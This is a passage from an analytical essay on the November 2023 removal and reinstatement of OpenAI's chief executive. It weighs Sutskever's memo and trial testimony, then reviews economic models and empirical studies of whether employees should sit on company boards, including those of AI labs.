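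It was also one of the easiest to verify. Kwon could have said what he had told Altman, and the safety board's records would have shown whether it had reviewed the model. Sutskever never spoke to Kwon about it. Under oath, he could not say whether the review had taken place or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. "Back then, I thought I knew it," he said, but he had known it only second-hand. He added that he had since learned nothing that changed his view of the facts, but that he had learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

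The claim about Y Combinator had passed through two people before it reached him. Paul Graham, who co-founded the firm, denied in 2024 that it had fired Altman and said that it had asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI. Graham is a friend of Altman's and may have described the events favorably. But a director who called Graham in 2023 would have learned that someone with direct knowledge disputed the story.

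Sutskever had first-hand knowledge of the episode involving Jakub Pachocki, the researcher whose promotion had reportedly placed him alongside Sutskever. The memo lists this as a case of Altman "undermining Ilya" and "pitting Jakub against Ilya". It was the part of the memo that Sutskever knew best and in which he had the most personal interest. The outside directors therefore could not discount his account as hearsay, but they needed to hear from Pachocki before accepting it.

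An older dispute in the memo raises a similar difficulty. Sutskever faulted Altman for failing to take a firm position when Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. He described the dispute under the heading "Dario versus Greg, Ilya". He said in the deposition that he did not know exactly what Amodei's conditions were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright. This is a reasonable criticism of a manager, but Sutskever was one of the two people whose authority Amodei's proposal would have reduced.

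Sutskever had presented the memo as an unfinished case. At several points he suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including the research executives Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, and he named the product executive Peter Welinder as a witness. He described second-hand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation". However, he had not discussed following up these suggestions with the other directors. He did not know whether anyone had contacted McGrew or Ryder, and to his knowledge no director had spoken to Welinder.

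The directors also needed to ask Murati, the memo's main source, what she wanted done. In recorded testimony that the jury heard in May 2026, she said that Altman told different people opposite things, had created chaos, and had at times deceived her. But she also said that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She agreed with much of the memo's criticism but disagreed with its conclusion. She also became interim chief executive when Altman left, so a careful board would have weighed her personal interest.

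Her testimony supports the memo's central charge, since a second executive has now described the same behaviour under oath. Nobody has shown that Sutskever invented or distorted anything. The weakness was that on November 17 the directors had a great deal of material that came from one person and was collected by another who wanted a particular result, and they had not asked Altman to respond to any of it.

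### Five days in November

The board announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the board but gave no examples. Brockman resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI's for-profit arm, had no warning. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

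Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. He misjudged them badly, although he worked there every day and was the best placed of the four directors to know their mood. McCauley and Toner could hardly have known it from occasional visits. Sutskever also told the jury that he had stayed off the internet for most of the weekend, so he did not know at first about Microsoft's offer to hire Altman, Brockman and other employees.

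At a meeting after Altman's removal, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at the time his answer was "definitely" no. On this question the chief scientist sided with the other executives against an outside director. His position may have reflected good judgement about the company, loyalty to colleagues, or both.

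On Friday morning, the three outside directors had needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman. Once Altman and Brockman were off the board, only four directors remained, and the three could outvote Sutskever on anything.

The other directors apparently disagreed with Sutskever that weekend about Anthropic. He testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. A call followed with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as much more supportive, especially Toner. The talks ended very quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. At the trial, Sutskever confirmed that the talks had taken place, but Toner has denied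 his version of them.

Little evidence favors either account of who supported what. Sutskever offered his as a recollection, and he could not recall whether anyone had argued for the merger. Earlier in the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer had asked him about Toner's connections. Toner had been associated with Open Philanthropy, which the former OpenAI director Holden Karnofsky ran, and Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei. This link does not show that Toner acted for Anthropic. But a board should disclose and discuss ties of this kind before it talks about a merger, and in this case the director with the tie was an outside director.

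On Monday, November 20, employees threatened in a public letter to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated him and Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 eventually signed, including Murati. Sutskever also signed, threatening to quit his job unless the board he sat on resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that morning that he said he "deeply regrets" his role in the removal.

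Sutskever told the jury that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, which is consistent with what he had reportedly told the board over the weekend. He could have signed for that reason without changing his mind about Altman. At the trial he still described Altman's conduct as "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AI. He seems to have concluded that removing Altman was right in principle but would do too much damage to the company.

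The directors reached an agreement with Altman late on Tuesday. He returned as chief executive, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Fortune reported that week that investors led by Microsoft had pushed for the changes. At the trial, Nadella denied that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement and described Microsoft's part as an effort to stabilise OpenAI (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

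### Sutskever's money

When the board removed Altman, the investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from OpenAI's employees at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The crisis put that sale in doubt, and a mass move to Microsoft would have left the shares worth very little. Nearly everyone who signed the letter therefore had a financial reason to want Altman back, whatever they thought of him.

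Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $5 billion in November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. Its value in November 2023 is less certain. Heath puts his vested shares at $4 billion when the board dismissed Altman, which would have been almost 5% of OpenAI at a company value of $86 billion. By May 2026, when OpenAI's value was $852 billion, $7 billion was only 0.8%. New shares issued to investors would have reduced his percentage, but a drop that large is hard to reconcile with his testimony that his interest had grown since he left. The $4 billion is most likely the value of his 2023 shares at a later price, and they were probably worth well under $1 billion at the time.

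In the deposition, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Sutskever whether he had been concerned about losing this equity, and Sutskever said no. His own lawyer then instructed him not to say what he had thought it was worth. Molo was asking about the Saturday after the removal, when Sutskever, by his own account, did not yet know about Microsoft's plans. His answer does not cover Monday, when he signed the letter and the danger to the shares was plain.

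The vote on Friday is better evidence of Sutskever's priorities. He risked a fortune to remove a chief executive whom investors admired, which is difficult to explain as self-interest. His financial conflict was much greater in the decision to bring Altman back, because reinstatement would benefit him and his colleagues and was also what investors wanted. Reuters reports that he voted for it, although OpenAI's 2019 rule on directors with stakes arguably barred him from doing so. His vote was unnecessary, since the three outside directors could decide the matter by themselves.

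### What Altman and the former directors say

Altman rejected the charge of dishonesty when he testified on May 12, 2026, calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He criticised how the board had handled his removal, spoke of "misunderstandings" between himself and the directors, and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He also said that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations, a natural result of the board's decision to dismiss him without putting them to him first. He described the events as an "incredible betrayal" and very painful.

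Toner said that the decision had no single cause. The directors had discussed among themselves "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to the board's oversight. In the 2024 podcast interview, she gave examples that did not come from Sutskever. She said that the board had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about safety processes.

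Shivon Zilis, who was a director when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, supported part of this at the trial. She said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that the company had released the chatbot "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she is not a disinterested witness in his lawsuit. But her account agrees with Toner's, and any director could make this complaint from direct experience.

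McCauley and Toner wrote in The Economist in May 2024 that senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". This part of their case does depend on insiders, and they could not explain it publicly in November 2023 without exposing the people who had confided in them. That may be one reason they said so little to Nadella, Murati and the staff.

### The WilmerHale review and the verdict

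As part of the settlement with Altman, OpenAI commissioned an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. Two new directors oversaw it: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. WilmerHale's lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including Sutskever, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report.

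According to the summary, the removal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between the board and Altman. The investigators found that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. The directors had believed that removing Altman would ease internal management problems and had not expected it to destabilise the company. They acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry, or giving Altman a chance to respond. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

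Sutskever's later testimony agrees with almost all of the findings about procedure. The finding about safety is harder to assess. A dispute over whether Altman had misrepresented a lawyer's view of a safety review concerns both trust and safety, but a short summary has to classify it as one or the other. Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers. Still, Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the agreement that brought Altman back, and the jury in Musk's case saw messages in which Altman and Nadella discussed who the new directors should be. The summary would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the report behind it.

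No court has decided whether Altman misled his board or whether the directors were right to remove him. In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of abandoning the charitable purpose he had funded, and he wanted the court to remove both men from their posts. OpenAI argued that he was trying to damage a competitor to his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had missed a three-year deadline to sue. Fortune (2026) reports that the jury did not rule on the merits and that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with its finding. She dismissed the case, and Musk vowed to appeal, according to PBS.

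### Did the chief scientist's seat help or harm?

One reading of these events is that an insider told the outside directors something they could not have seen for themselves. Sworn testimony partly supports this. Toner dates the decision from Sutskever's approach, and Murati has since confirmed the main charge. The outside directors had seen how Altman dealt with the board but could not see how he treated his executives.

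However, most of the information came from Murati, who was not on the board. A board that regularly met senior executives without Altman might have heard it from her directly, along with her opinion that he should stay. Nor did having a seat lead Sutskever to speak up quickly. He considered Altman's removal for at least a year but waited until he thought enough directors might vote for it, as one would expect of a director who depended on the chief executive. Three outside directors left the board during that year, and any of them might have wanted to hear his views.

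A less flattering reading is that Sutskever was an executive with a conflict of interest, acting on a workplace grievance. The memo offers some support for this view in the complaint about Pachocki and the old quarrel over who would run research. So does the companion memo about Brockman, whom Sutskever linked to the Pachocki episode. Nadella mentioned possible "jealousies", though he was guessing at the motives of people who had declined to explain themselves.

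Pachocki's promotion may have hardened Sutskever's view of Altman, but it probably didn't create it. By November 2023 Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and press reports at the time described the promotion as recent. He also didn't try to take Altman's job. Three directors with no place in OpenAI's research hierarchy also concluded that Altman should go, partly on grounds of their own, and a grievance over the promotion cannot explain their votes. But it could well have influenced which incidents Sutskever put into the memo and how he described them. The outside directors could not correct for that because they did not check the memo's claims.

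Sutskever's explanation was that the process was "rushed" and the board was inexperienced in board matters. WilmerHale's findings, Nadella's complaint and Murati's unanswered request for reasons are consistent with this. Most of the mistakes had nothing to do with a chief scientist's conflict of interest. Any board should have prepared an explanation for the staff and the largest investor, and made sure the interim chief executive supported the decision before announcing it.

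More experienced directors would still have faced some difficulties, though, because the make-up of the board accounts for some of the haste. Half of the directors were employees, and two of those were the subjects of the memos. The three outside directors could not set up a formal investigation if all three employees opposed it, and every interview with a witness such as Kwon increased the chance that Altman would hear of it. Their majority depended on Sutskever, who worked for Altman and might back out. A slow, thorough inquiry was therefore risky, and acting quickly must have seemed prudent. With two more outside directors, they could have voted to hire investigators, let Sutskever give his evidence as a witness, heard Altman's reply and decided without needing Sutskever's vote.

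## Why a board might want insiders: the economic models

In 2023, OpenAI's outside directors needed Sutskever's knowledge as well as his vote. Economists have modelled this kind of dependence since the 1980s. In their models, employees know more about the company than the outsiders who oversee them, but have somewhat different goals for it. Several of the models support giving employees some board seats, though for conflicting reasons, and the oldest of these makes an exception for nonprofits.

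### Separating proposals from approval

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, consider organisations whose managers bear little of the financial cost of their mistakes. They divide every decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the result. Proposing and carrying out are "decision management", and approving and monitoring are "decision control". They hypothesise that such organisations survive by separating decision management from decision control, with a board at the top.

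Managers can still serve as directors. The same person may manage some decisions and control others, as long as nobody has exclusive power to both manage and control the same decision. A chief scientist could vote on the sales budget, and even on a research budget if other directors also had to approve it.

Fama and Jensen expect a large listed company to have several top managers on its board, because people who work together easily learn about one another. The board can ask each manager about their own proposals and how the others are performing, then use the answers to set pay and choose between plans. Outside directors settle disagreements among the managers and handle matters on which managers can't be trusted to judge themselves, such as executive pay. Fama and Jensen also expect that, to keep the information coming, a top manager can effectively be fired only with the board's consent,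 especially if the manager is a director. This protects a chief scientist from being fired but doesn't prevent a loss of standing like the one that came with Jakub Pachocki's promotion.

Fama and Jensen's case for insiders depends on the stock market. If the managers of a listed company and the outsiders they chose for the board run it badly, someone can buy the shares and replace the board. Nobody can buy a nonprofit, so its donors have no such protection, and a board of employees and their friends could waste the donations. According to Fama and Jensen, this is why nonprofit boards generally have few if any employees as voting members. University trustees, who are mostly donors and seldom experts in research, rely instead on reports from faculty bodies and reviews by academics elsewhere.

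By this reasoning, OpenAI had far too many employees on its board in 2023, when they held half the seats. The comparison is imperfect because Fama and Jensen were thinking of donors, while OpenAI had raised billions from investors in its for-profit arm. But those investors, like donors, could not buy control of the nonprofit's board.

The weak point of the theory is that Fama and Jensen infer from the survival of common arrangements that they are efficient. An arrangement can also survive because managers like it.

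### Rewarding candour with the top job

Protection from dismissal makes it safer for a manager to speak, but does not give them a reason to. In the model in Raheja's *Determinants of Board Size and Composition* (2005), the reason is the chance to become chief executive. The board decides which projects to accept and who will be the next chief executive. Insiders know how good a project is, but they benefit personally from some bad ones and depend on the current chief executive. Outsiders want what stockholders want, but assessing a project without any insider's help would take them too much effort. They can get that help because they control the succession, so an insider who reveals a bad project has a better chance of getting the top job.

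In Raheja's model, adding insiders increases competition for the succession, which makes them more candid, but it also adds votes for projects that suit them. Adding outsiders makes it easier to reject those projects, but a larger group of outsiders finds it harder to coordinate. Raheja concludes that the right size and mix differ from firm to firm. She therefore criticised the American rules of the early 2000s that required many outside directors. Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005) reports her warning that the rules could be disastrous for certain types of company.

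The chance to become chief executive is a poor reward for a scientist who, like Sutskever, shows little sign of wanting to run the company. Outside directors could instead offer something like a protected research budget. A scientist who does want the job has a reason to exaggerate the chief executive's failures as well as to expose them. In Raheja's model, outside directors still have to do some checking of their own, which an insider's help makes practical. OpenAI's outside directors did no such checking of Sutskever's memo.

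### Why a strict board may hear less

In Raheja's model, insiders inform on management. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, consider what the chief executive chooses to disclose. The board in their model both advises and monitors the chief executive, and it does both better with more information. Suppose a training run is three months late. A chief executive who tells the directors may get useful advice, but also gives them grounds for closer supervision. A more independent board will supervise more closely, so the chief executive has more reason to keep quiet. Stockholders can therefore be better off with a board friendly to management, since the gain in advice may outweigh the loss in monitoring.

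One remedy is for directors to promise not to hold what they learn against the chief executive, but it is hard to see how they could keep that promise after learning something alarming. Another is to have two boards, one to advise and one to monitor. Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare this system, which is common in Europe, with a single board.

It is unclear whether their argument favours a seat for the chief scientist. If the chief scientist always votes with the chief executive, the seat makes the board friendlier, and the chief executive may disclose more. If the chief scientist is independent-minded, the chief executive gains little by hiding a late training run from the board, because the chief scientist already knows about it. But a chief executive who fears what the chief scientist will tell the board may start hiding things from the chief scientist too, which would harm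 both the research and the board.

Insiders with board seats may still not tell the outside directors what they know. The three employees on OpenAI's board presumably knew in advance about the release of ChatGPT, but according to Helen Toner, one of the outside directors, the outsiders learned of it from Twitter.

Later work has complicated the case for friendly boards. In *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, Gregor and Michaeli (2024) model a chief executive who gathers information about a project and then decides whether to bring it to the board. They identify a new reason a company may invest better when the board's preferences differ from the chief executive's.

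### When insiders should control the board

Harris and Raviv (2005), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, go further and ask when stockholders would want insiders in charge of the whole board. The board has to choose the scale of something, which could be the size of a training run. The best scale is the sum of two numbers: *a*, which only the insiders know, and *p*, which the outsiders can learn if they make an effort. If the board chooses scale *s*, profit is

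π₀ − (*s* − (*a* + *p*))²

where π₀ is the profit from a perfect choice. Outsiders want to maximise profit. Insiders want a scale that is larger by a fixed amount *b*, perhaps because they enjoy running bigger projects. If insiders know everything and choose for themselves, they overshoot by *b* and the company loses *b*².

The outsiders could ask for *a* and decide themselves, but they couldn't trust an exact answer because the insiders are biased. Suppose that *a* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 10, that *b* is 1, and that *p* is already known. These numbers are invented, but the results follow from Harris and Raviv's formulas. If the outsiders would believe any figure, an insider would add 1 to the true value, and the outsiders know this. The most informative report they can trust gives only a range for *a*, either 0 to 3 or 3 to 10. The outsiders then choose the midpoint of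 that range, and their average loss is about 3.1. Their loss would be only 1 if they let the insiders choose.

If the bias is 3, the outsiders should instead decide for themselves. The insiders' reports are then worthless, so the outsiders do best to assume that *a* is 5, which gives them an average loss of 8.3. Leaving the choice to the insiders would give them a loss of 9.

Since outsiders who control a board can always hand a decision to the insiders, it might seem that they should always have control. Harris and Raviv give two reasons why this is wrong:

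- Outsiders who have learned *p* hand over decisions less often than would be best for profit. In some cases the company would even do better if they had not learned it.
- Insiders never hand a decision to outsiders who know nothing. Outsiders who want a say on a board run by insiders therefore have to study the company, and may study it harder than they would if they were in charge.

The outsiders' effort also falls as their number grows, because each relies on the others to do the work. Harris and Raviv find that stockholders prefer insiders in control when the insiders' information matters much more than anything the outsiders could learn. In the clearest case, it is more than six times as important, measured by how widely *a* and *p* can vary. If the two kinds of information matter about equally, stockholders generally prefer outsiders in control. Harris and Raviv suggest that insiders'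 information may matter much more at technology startups, which may therefore have insider-controlled boards with few outsiders.

An experiment by Gillette, Noe and Rebello suggests that outsiders can make insiders more selective even when the outsiders know little themselves. Uninformed outsiders could veto projects that informed insiders wanted to accept regardless of quality. The average project lost money, and the groups could have vetoed everything, but in the great majority of trials they accepted only the good projects.

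Researchers at an AI lab, like the insiders at Harris and Raviv's startup, know a lot that outsiders do not. But all the insiders in their model have the same information and bias, so a chief scientist would have nothing to add to what the chief executive reports. The model may justify letting management run a young company, but it gives no reason for the chief executive's subordinate to have a vote as well.

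A board can also have insiders without giving them control. In *Consensus in Diverse Corporate Boards*, Baranchuk and Dybvig model bargaining among directors with varying degrees of independence. They find that on a large board whose members do not disagree too widely, a new director's information matters more than the director's effect on the bargaining. They recommend a supermajority of outsiders, which would leave room for one or two well-informed employees.

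### How employees can restrain a chief executive without a board seat

*The Internal Governance of Firms* (Acharya, Myers and Rajan, 2009) describes how a younger manager, rather than the board, can restrain a chief executive. In the model, the chief executive is selfish, about to retire, and would prefer to take all the company's cash and invest nothing. But this year's cash depends partly on the effort of the manager, who expects to take over. If the chief executive leaves nothing behind, the manager has no reason to work hard, and there is less cash to take.

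The chief executive therefore commits to an investment before the manager decides how hard to work. An extra dollar of investment is worthwhile to the chief executive only if the extra effort it inspires brings in at least a dollar of cash this year. That can happen only if a better-equipped company makes the manager's skills more valuable. If it does, even a chief executive who doesn't care about the company's future will invest in it.

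The restraint is strongest when the chief executive and the manager both contribute to the company's earnings. A chief executive who earns nearly all the money has little need for the manager's effort. If the manager earns nearly all of it, the skills she is learning will be of little use once she becomes chief executive. She must also expect something from this company that she could not get elsewhere, or she would not care about its future. Acharya and colleagues support their assumption about succession with data on large and medium-sized American companies, in which nearly 80% of new chief executives had been among the other top executives the year before.

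Managers in this model restrain the chief executive by withdrawing effort, without complaining or coordinating. Acharya and colleagues note that speaking up is probably an easy way to get fired, and compare the withdrawal of effort to an implicit strike. A chief scientist could restrain a chief executive this way without being a director. The disadvantage is that outside directors learn nothing from it, and may only see research slow down without knowing why.

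Employees can use the same power against a board, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to leave in November 2023. In the model, the staff's interest in the company's future protects the company from a bad chief executive. At OpenAI, most of the staff evidently thought the directors were a greater danger to that future than the chief executive was.

### An illustration: when is it worth speaking up?

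A simple example brings together several of these ideas. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers. An insider knows something damaging about the chief executive and can report it to the outside directors. If the board acts on the report, the insider gains 10, and if it does not, the chief executive finds out and the insider loses 30. Silence is worth 0. If *q* is the chance that the board acts, the insider expects to receive

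10*q* − 30(1 − *q*) = 40*q* − 30

which is positive only if *q* is greater than 75%. An insider who thinks there is a 70% chance of success will stay silent, even though the board would probably have acted.

The chance that the board votes to act depends on who else is on it. Suppose each outsider who hears the report has an 80% chance of voting to act, independently of the others, while the other employees on the board always vote against. All the directors attend, and a motion needs a majority.

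| Board | Outside votes needed | Chance of action | Insider's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine directors, three of them employees | 4 of 6 | 90% | +6.0 |
| Seven directors, two of them employees | 3 of 5 | 94% | +7.7 |
| Six directors, three of them employees | 3 of 3 | 51% | −9.5 |
| Nine directors, three of them employees, and the insider abstains | 5 of 6 | 66% | −3.8 |

The boards of nine and six include the same number of employees, as OpenAI's board did at the end of 2022 and in the summer of 2023. Losing three outsiders lowers the chance of action from well above the threshold to well below it, because every remaining outsider has to agree. The last row shows a drawback of recusal. An insider who will not vote needs more support from the outsiders, and may decide not to report at all.

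These figures exaggerate the effect of board size, because real directors talk to one another before they vote. If the outsiders always voted as a group, the chance would be 80% on every board and the insider would speak on all of them. But discussion does not always produce agreement. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2018) show in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover* that a board can keep an incompetent chief executive because its directors fail to coordinate, even when most of them privately have evidence against the executive.

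The outcome also depends on how likely each outsider is to vote for action. If the six outsiders on the larger board were each only 50% likely to do so, the chance of the board acting would fall to 34%. The smaller board would act 86% of the time if its three outsiders were each 95% likely to vote for action. Sutskever apparently reasoned similarly when he waited for a board less friendly to Altman, even though he then needed every outsider's vote.

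A loyal workforce lowers the chance further, since a decision that the board soon reverses doesn't help the insider. Suppose the board of nine acts 90% of the time, but in a quarter of those cases the staff threaten to leave and the directors back down. The chance of lasting action is then about 68%, and the insider stays silent. In this example, a 17% risk of reversal is enough to cancel the advantage of a large outside majority. Directors who foresee a revolt may also be less willing to vote for action.

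A board can lower this threshold. Protecting insiders from reprisals, as Fama and Jensen expect boards to do, might reduce the loss from 30 to 10, and a 50% chance of success would then be enough. Raising the gain from 10 to 30, for instance by offering the prospect of succession, as in Raheja's model, would have the same effect. But the calculation is the same whether or not the report is true, so a larger reward for successful accusations would also attract false ones. Protection therefore seems the better choice.

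### What the models leave out for an AI lab

Most of these models measure a decision by the money it earns. In Harris and Raviv's model, outside directors want to maximize profit and are paid in shares, so they represent the owners faithfully. The directors of a nonprofit lab have to pursue a purpose such as making AI safe and widely beneficial, and two honest directors may disagree about whether a release serves it. That makes it harder to identify biased insiders and to reward good advice. Fama and Jensen discuss nonprofits, but they are concerned with the misuse of donations, and a lab could spend every dollar as its donors wished and still release a dangerous model.

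Much of the harm from such a release would fall on people with no stake in the lab. Harris and Raviv's formula can be extended to include this harm. If each unit of scale does 2 units of harm to the public, the best scale for society as a whole is 1 below the one that maximises profit. Insiders with a bias of 1 would exceed that scale by 2, and outside directors who served the stockholders perfectly would still exceed it by 1, so replacing insiders with outsiders would correct only half of the error. Correcting the rest would require directors with a duty to the public, or a law that makes the lab pay for the harm. The public also cannot rely on the restraint that Acharya and colleagues describe, since employees who want their company to prosper may be as keen on a risky release as the chief executive.

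A chief scientist concerned about safety may also want a smaller scale than the chief executive does. Harris and Raviv's model cannot represent this disagreement because all its insiders have the same bias, but the disagreement may be the best reason to have both people on the board. Outsiders who know that one favours larger training runs and the other smaller ones can learn more from hearing them argue than from hearing either alone, provided that the chief scientist dares to speak freely.

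The remaining difficulty is that a chief scientist on the board reviews their own work. Harris and Raviv assume that insiders learn the truth without effort in the course of their jobs, so the only question is whether they will share it. But a research head who says that a new model is safe may be sincere and mistaken. Protecting scientists from dismissal or promising them promotion will not reveal an error they have not noticed. Colleagues can catch some of these errors, as Fama and Jensen expect, but the chief scientist's colleagues in research are mostly their subordinates. University trustees deal with this by sending research to reviewers at other institutions. A lab's outside directors could do the same with a safety evaluation, provided they choose the reviewers themselves.

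## What studies of company boards have found about inside directors

The economic models give good reasons both for putting employees on a board and for keeping them off, so only evidence can settle which reasons matter more in practice. Most of the evidence comes from listed American companies, which have to publish their profits and the names of their directors. Inside directors there seem to help most when they have a reputation beyond their employer and when the business depends on research. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, though, because companies choose their own boards, so differences in performance may not be due to the directors.

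### The selection problem

Suppose inside directors have no effect on a company's value. Of 200 companies, 100 do complicated research, and investors value them at 3 times the book value of their assets. The other 100 run simple businesses valued at 1.5 times book value. Outsiders find the research hard to follow, so 60 of the research companies have an inside director besides the chief executive, compared with 20 of the simple ones.

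The 80 companies with such a director are then worth 2.6 times book value on average, compared with 2.0 times for the other 120. The directors in this example add nothing to a company's value, and the difference comes entirely from the kind of company that appoints them. An economist who compared the two groups might still conclude that an inside director adds about 30%.

Even comparisons limited to research companies can mislead, because those companies differ in ways that outsiders cannot observe, such as how promising the board thinks an unannounced product is. Success can also lead to more insiders, since a chief executive who has had several good years gains influence over the board and may use it to bring in loyal subordinates. The insiders then look like a cause of the success. Some economists who account for how directors are chosen find no reliable link between the share of insiders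 and company performance.

Researchers have four main ways of dealing with selection:

- They can use a rule change that forces some companies to alter their boards and leaves others alone, and compare how the two groups fare afterwards.
- They can look for an "instrument", something that affects whether a company has inside directors but has no other effect on its results. Two-stage least squares, a common method, uses only the variation in boards that the instrument predicts.
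- They can estimate how likely each company was to appoint insiders, and use that estimate to correct the comparison. The usual version is the Heckman selection model.
- They can compare each company with itself over time, using what economists call fixed effects. This removes the influence of permanent traits but not of anything that changed along with the board.

### What happened when the exchanges required independent boards

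The most useful rule change for researchers came after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require a majority of independent directors, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). Companies that already complied are an imperfect comparison group. A company that still lacked an independent majority in 2003 was probably unusual in other respects, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 was changing accounting rules for both groups at the same time.

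Bowen and Taillard (2025) avoided some of these problems by comparing two groups of companies that both fell short of the new standard. One group had to replace directors, while the other could keep the same people and reclassify them as independent, for example because a former employee had been gone for three years. Which group a company fell into depended largely on its directors' histories before the rule existed, so the board had little choice.

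The two groups had followed similar trends before the change. Afterwards, return on assets at the companies that had to replace directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to the others. A company that would otherwise have earned 8% on its assets would have earned 5.3%. Overheads rose and each worker produced less, which Bowen and Taillard attribute to the loss of directors who knew how the business ran.

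This is probably the best evidence that knowledge of the company is worth having on a board, but it applies less to directors who still work at the company than it first appears to. The directors whom companies could reclassify were no longer employees, so they knew the company from the inside but had no boss there. Some of the loss may also come from the disruption of replacing directors in a hurry. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Were Non-Independent Boards Really Captured Before Sarbanes-Oxley?*, an earlier account of the same research design, describes clean evidence on the average effect of these rules as "limited and contested".

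The result suggests that an AI lab could consider a former chief scientist as a director. After three years away, a former chief scientist could meet Nasdaq's employment test and would no longer depend on the chief executive for a job. Their knowledge would also be three years out of date, which matters more in AI than in most industries.

### Insiders with a reputation elsewhere

Economists long treated inside directors as one group. In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, Masulis and Mobbs (2011) distinguished those who also sat on the board of an unrelated company from the rest. An outside seat suggests that another company values the executive's judgement. It also makes the executive better known to other employers, and so less dependent on their own chief executive.

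The sample covered 2,137 American companies from 1997 to 2006, excluding banks, utilities and companies whose chief executive was 64 or older. The last exclusion matters because boards often add an insider shortly before the chief executive is replaced. Almost half the companies had an inside director besides the chief executive and the chair, but only a tenth of these insiders sat on another company's board.

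Masulis and Mobbs used a Heckman model to account for companies' choice of whether to have inside directors. Replacing an inside director who had no seat on another company's board with one who did was associated with annual operating cash flow that was higher by 1.32% of assets, or about $72 million at a company of average size. It was also associated with an 8.8% higher ratio of market value to book value. The link with market value remained when they compared each company with itself over time.

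The two kinds of insider also differed in when companies appointed them and how investors reacted to them:

| | Insiders with an outside seat | Other insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that spend heavily on research | More common | Less common |
| Companies whose chief executive owns many shares | No more common | More common |
| Companies that have recently done well | No more common | More common |
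| Share price when the insider's departure becomes public | Falls by 1.1% | No significant change |
| Share price when the company bids for another | Small rise, not significant | Significant fall |

Only the right-hand column fits the suspicion that powerful chief executives fill boards with allies. The left-hand column weakens the argument that the outside seats came after success.

It remains unclear whether an outside seat improves an inside director or merely identifies a good one. Masulis and Mobbs compared 91 companies whose insider had just gained a first outside seat with similar companies whose insiders had none. Operating performance rose by 0.8 points at the 91 companies and fell by 1.6 at the comparison companies. Masulis and Mobbs call these basis points, but the coefficients almost certainly mean percentage points. Shares in the insiders' own companies rose by 0.84% on news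 of the outside appointment, whereas investors had shown no significant reaction when many of the same executives joined their own companies' boards.

Two findings suggest, though only indirectly, that outside seats change inside directors' behaviour. The benefits were greatest at research-intensive companies, where an insider's willingness to share information matters most. Investors were also no more impressed by an invitation from a larger company, as they ought to have been if the appointment had simply shown them that the company had a talented executive. However, the seats were not assigned at random, and companies that expect a good year may be more willing to let their executives join other boards.

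A leading AI scientist can get much of the same independence without a second board seat, because rival labs would hire them. But a rival's offer has to be worth more than what the scientist would give up by leaving. Sutskever could have found work anywhere in the field, though he might have lost unvested equity if he left OpenAI.

### Does a possible successor make dismissal more likely?

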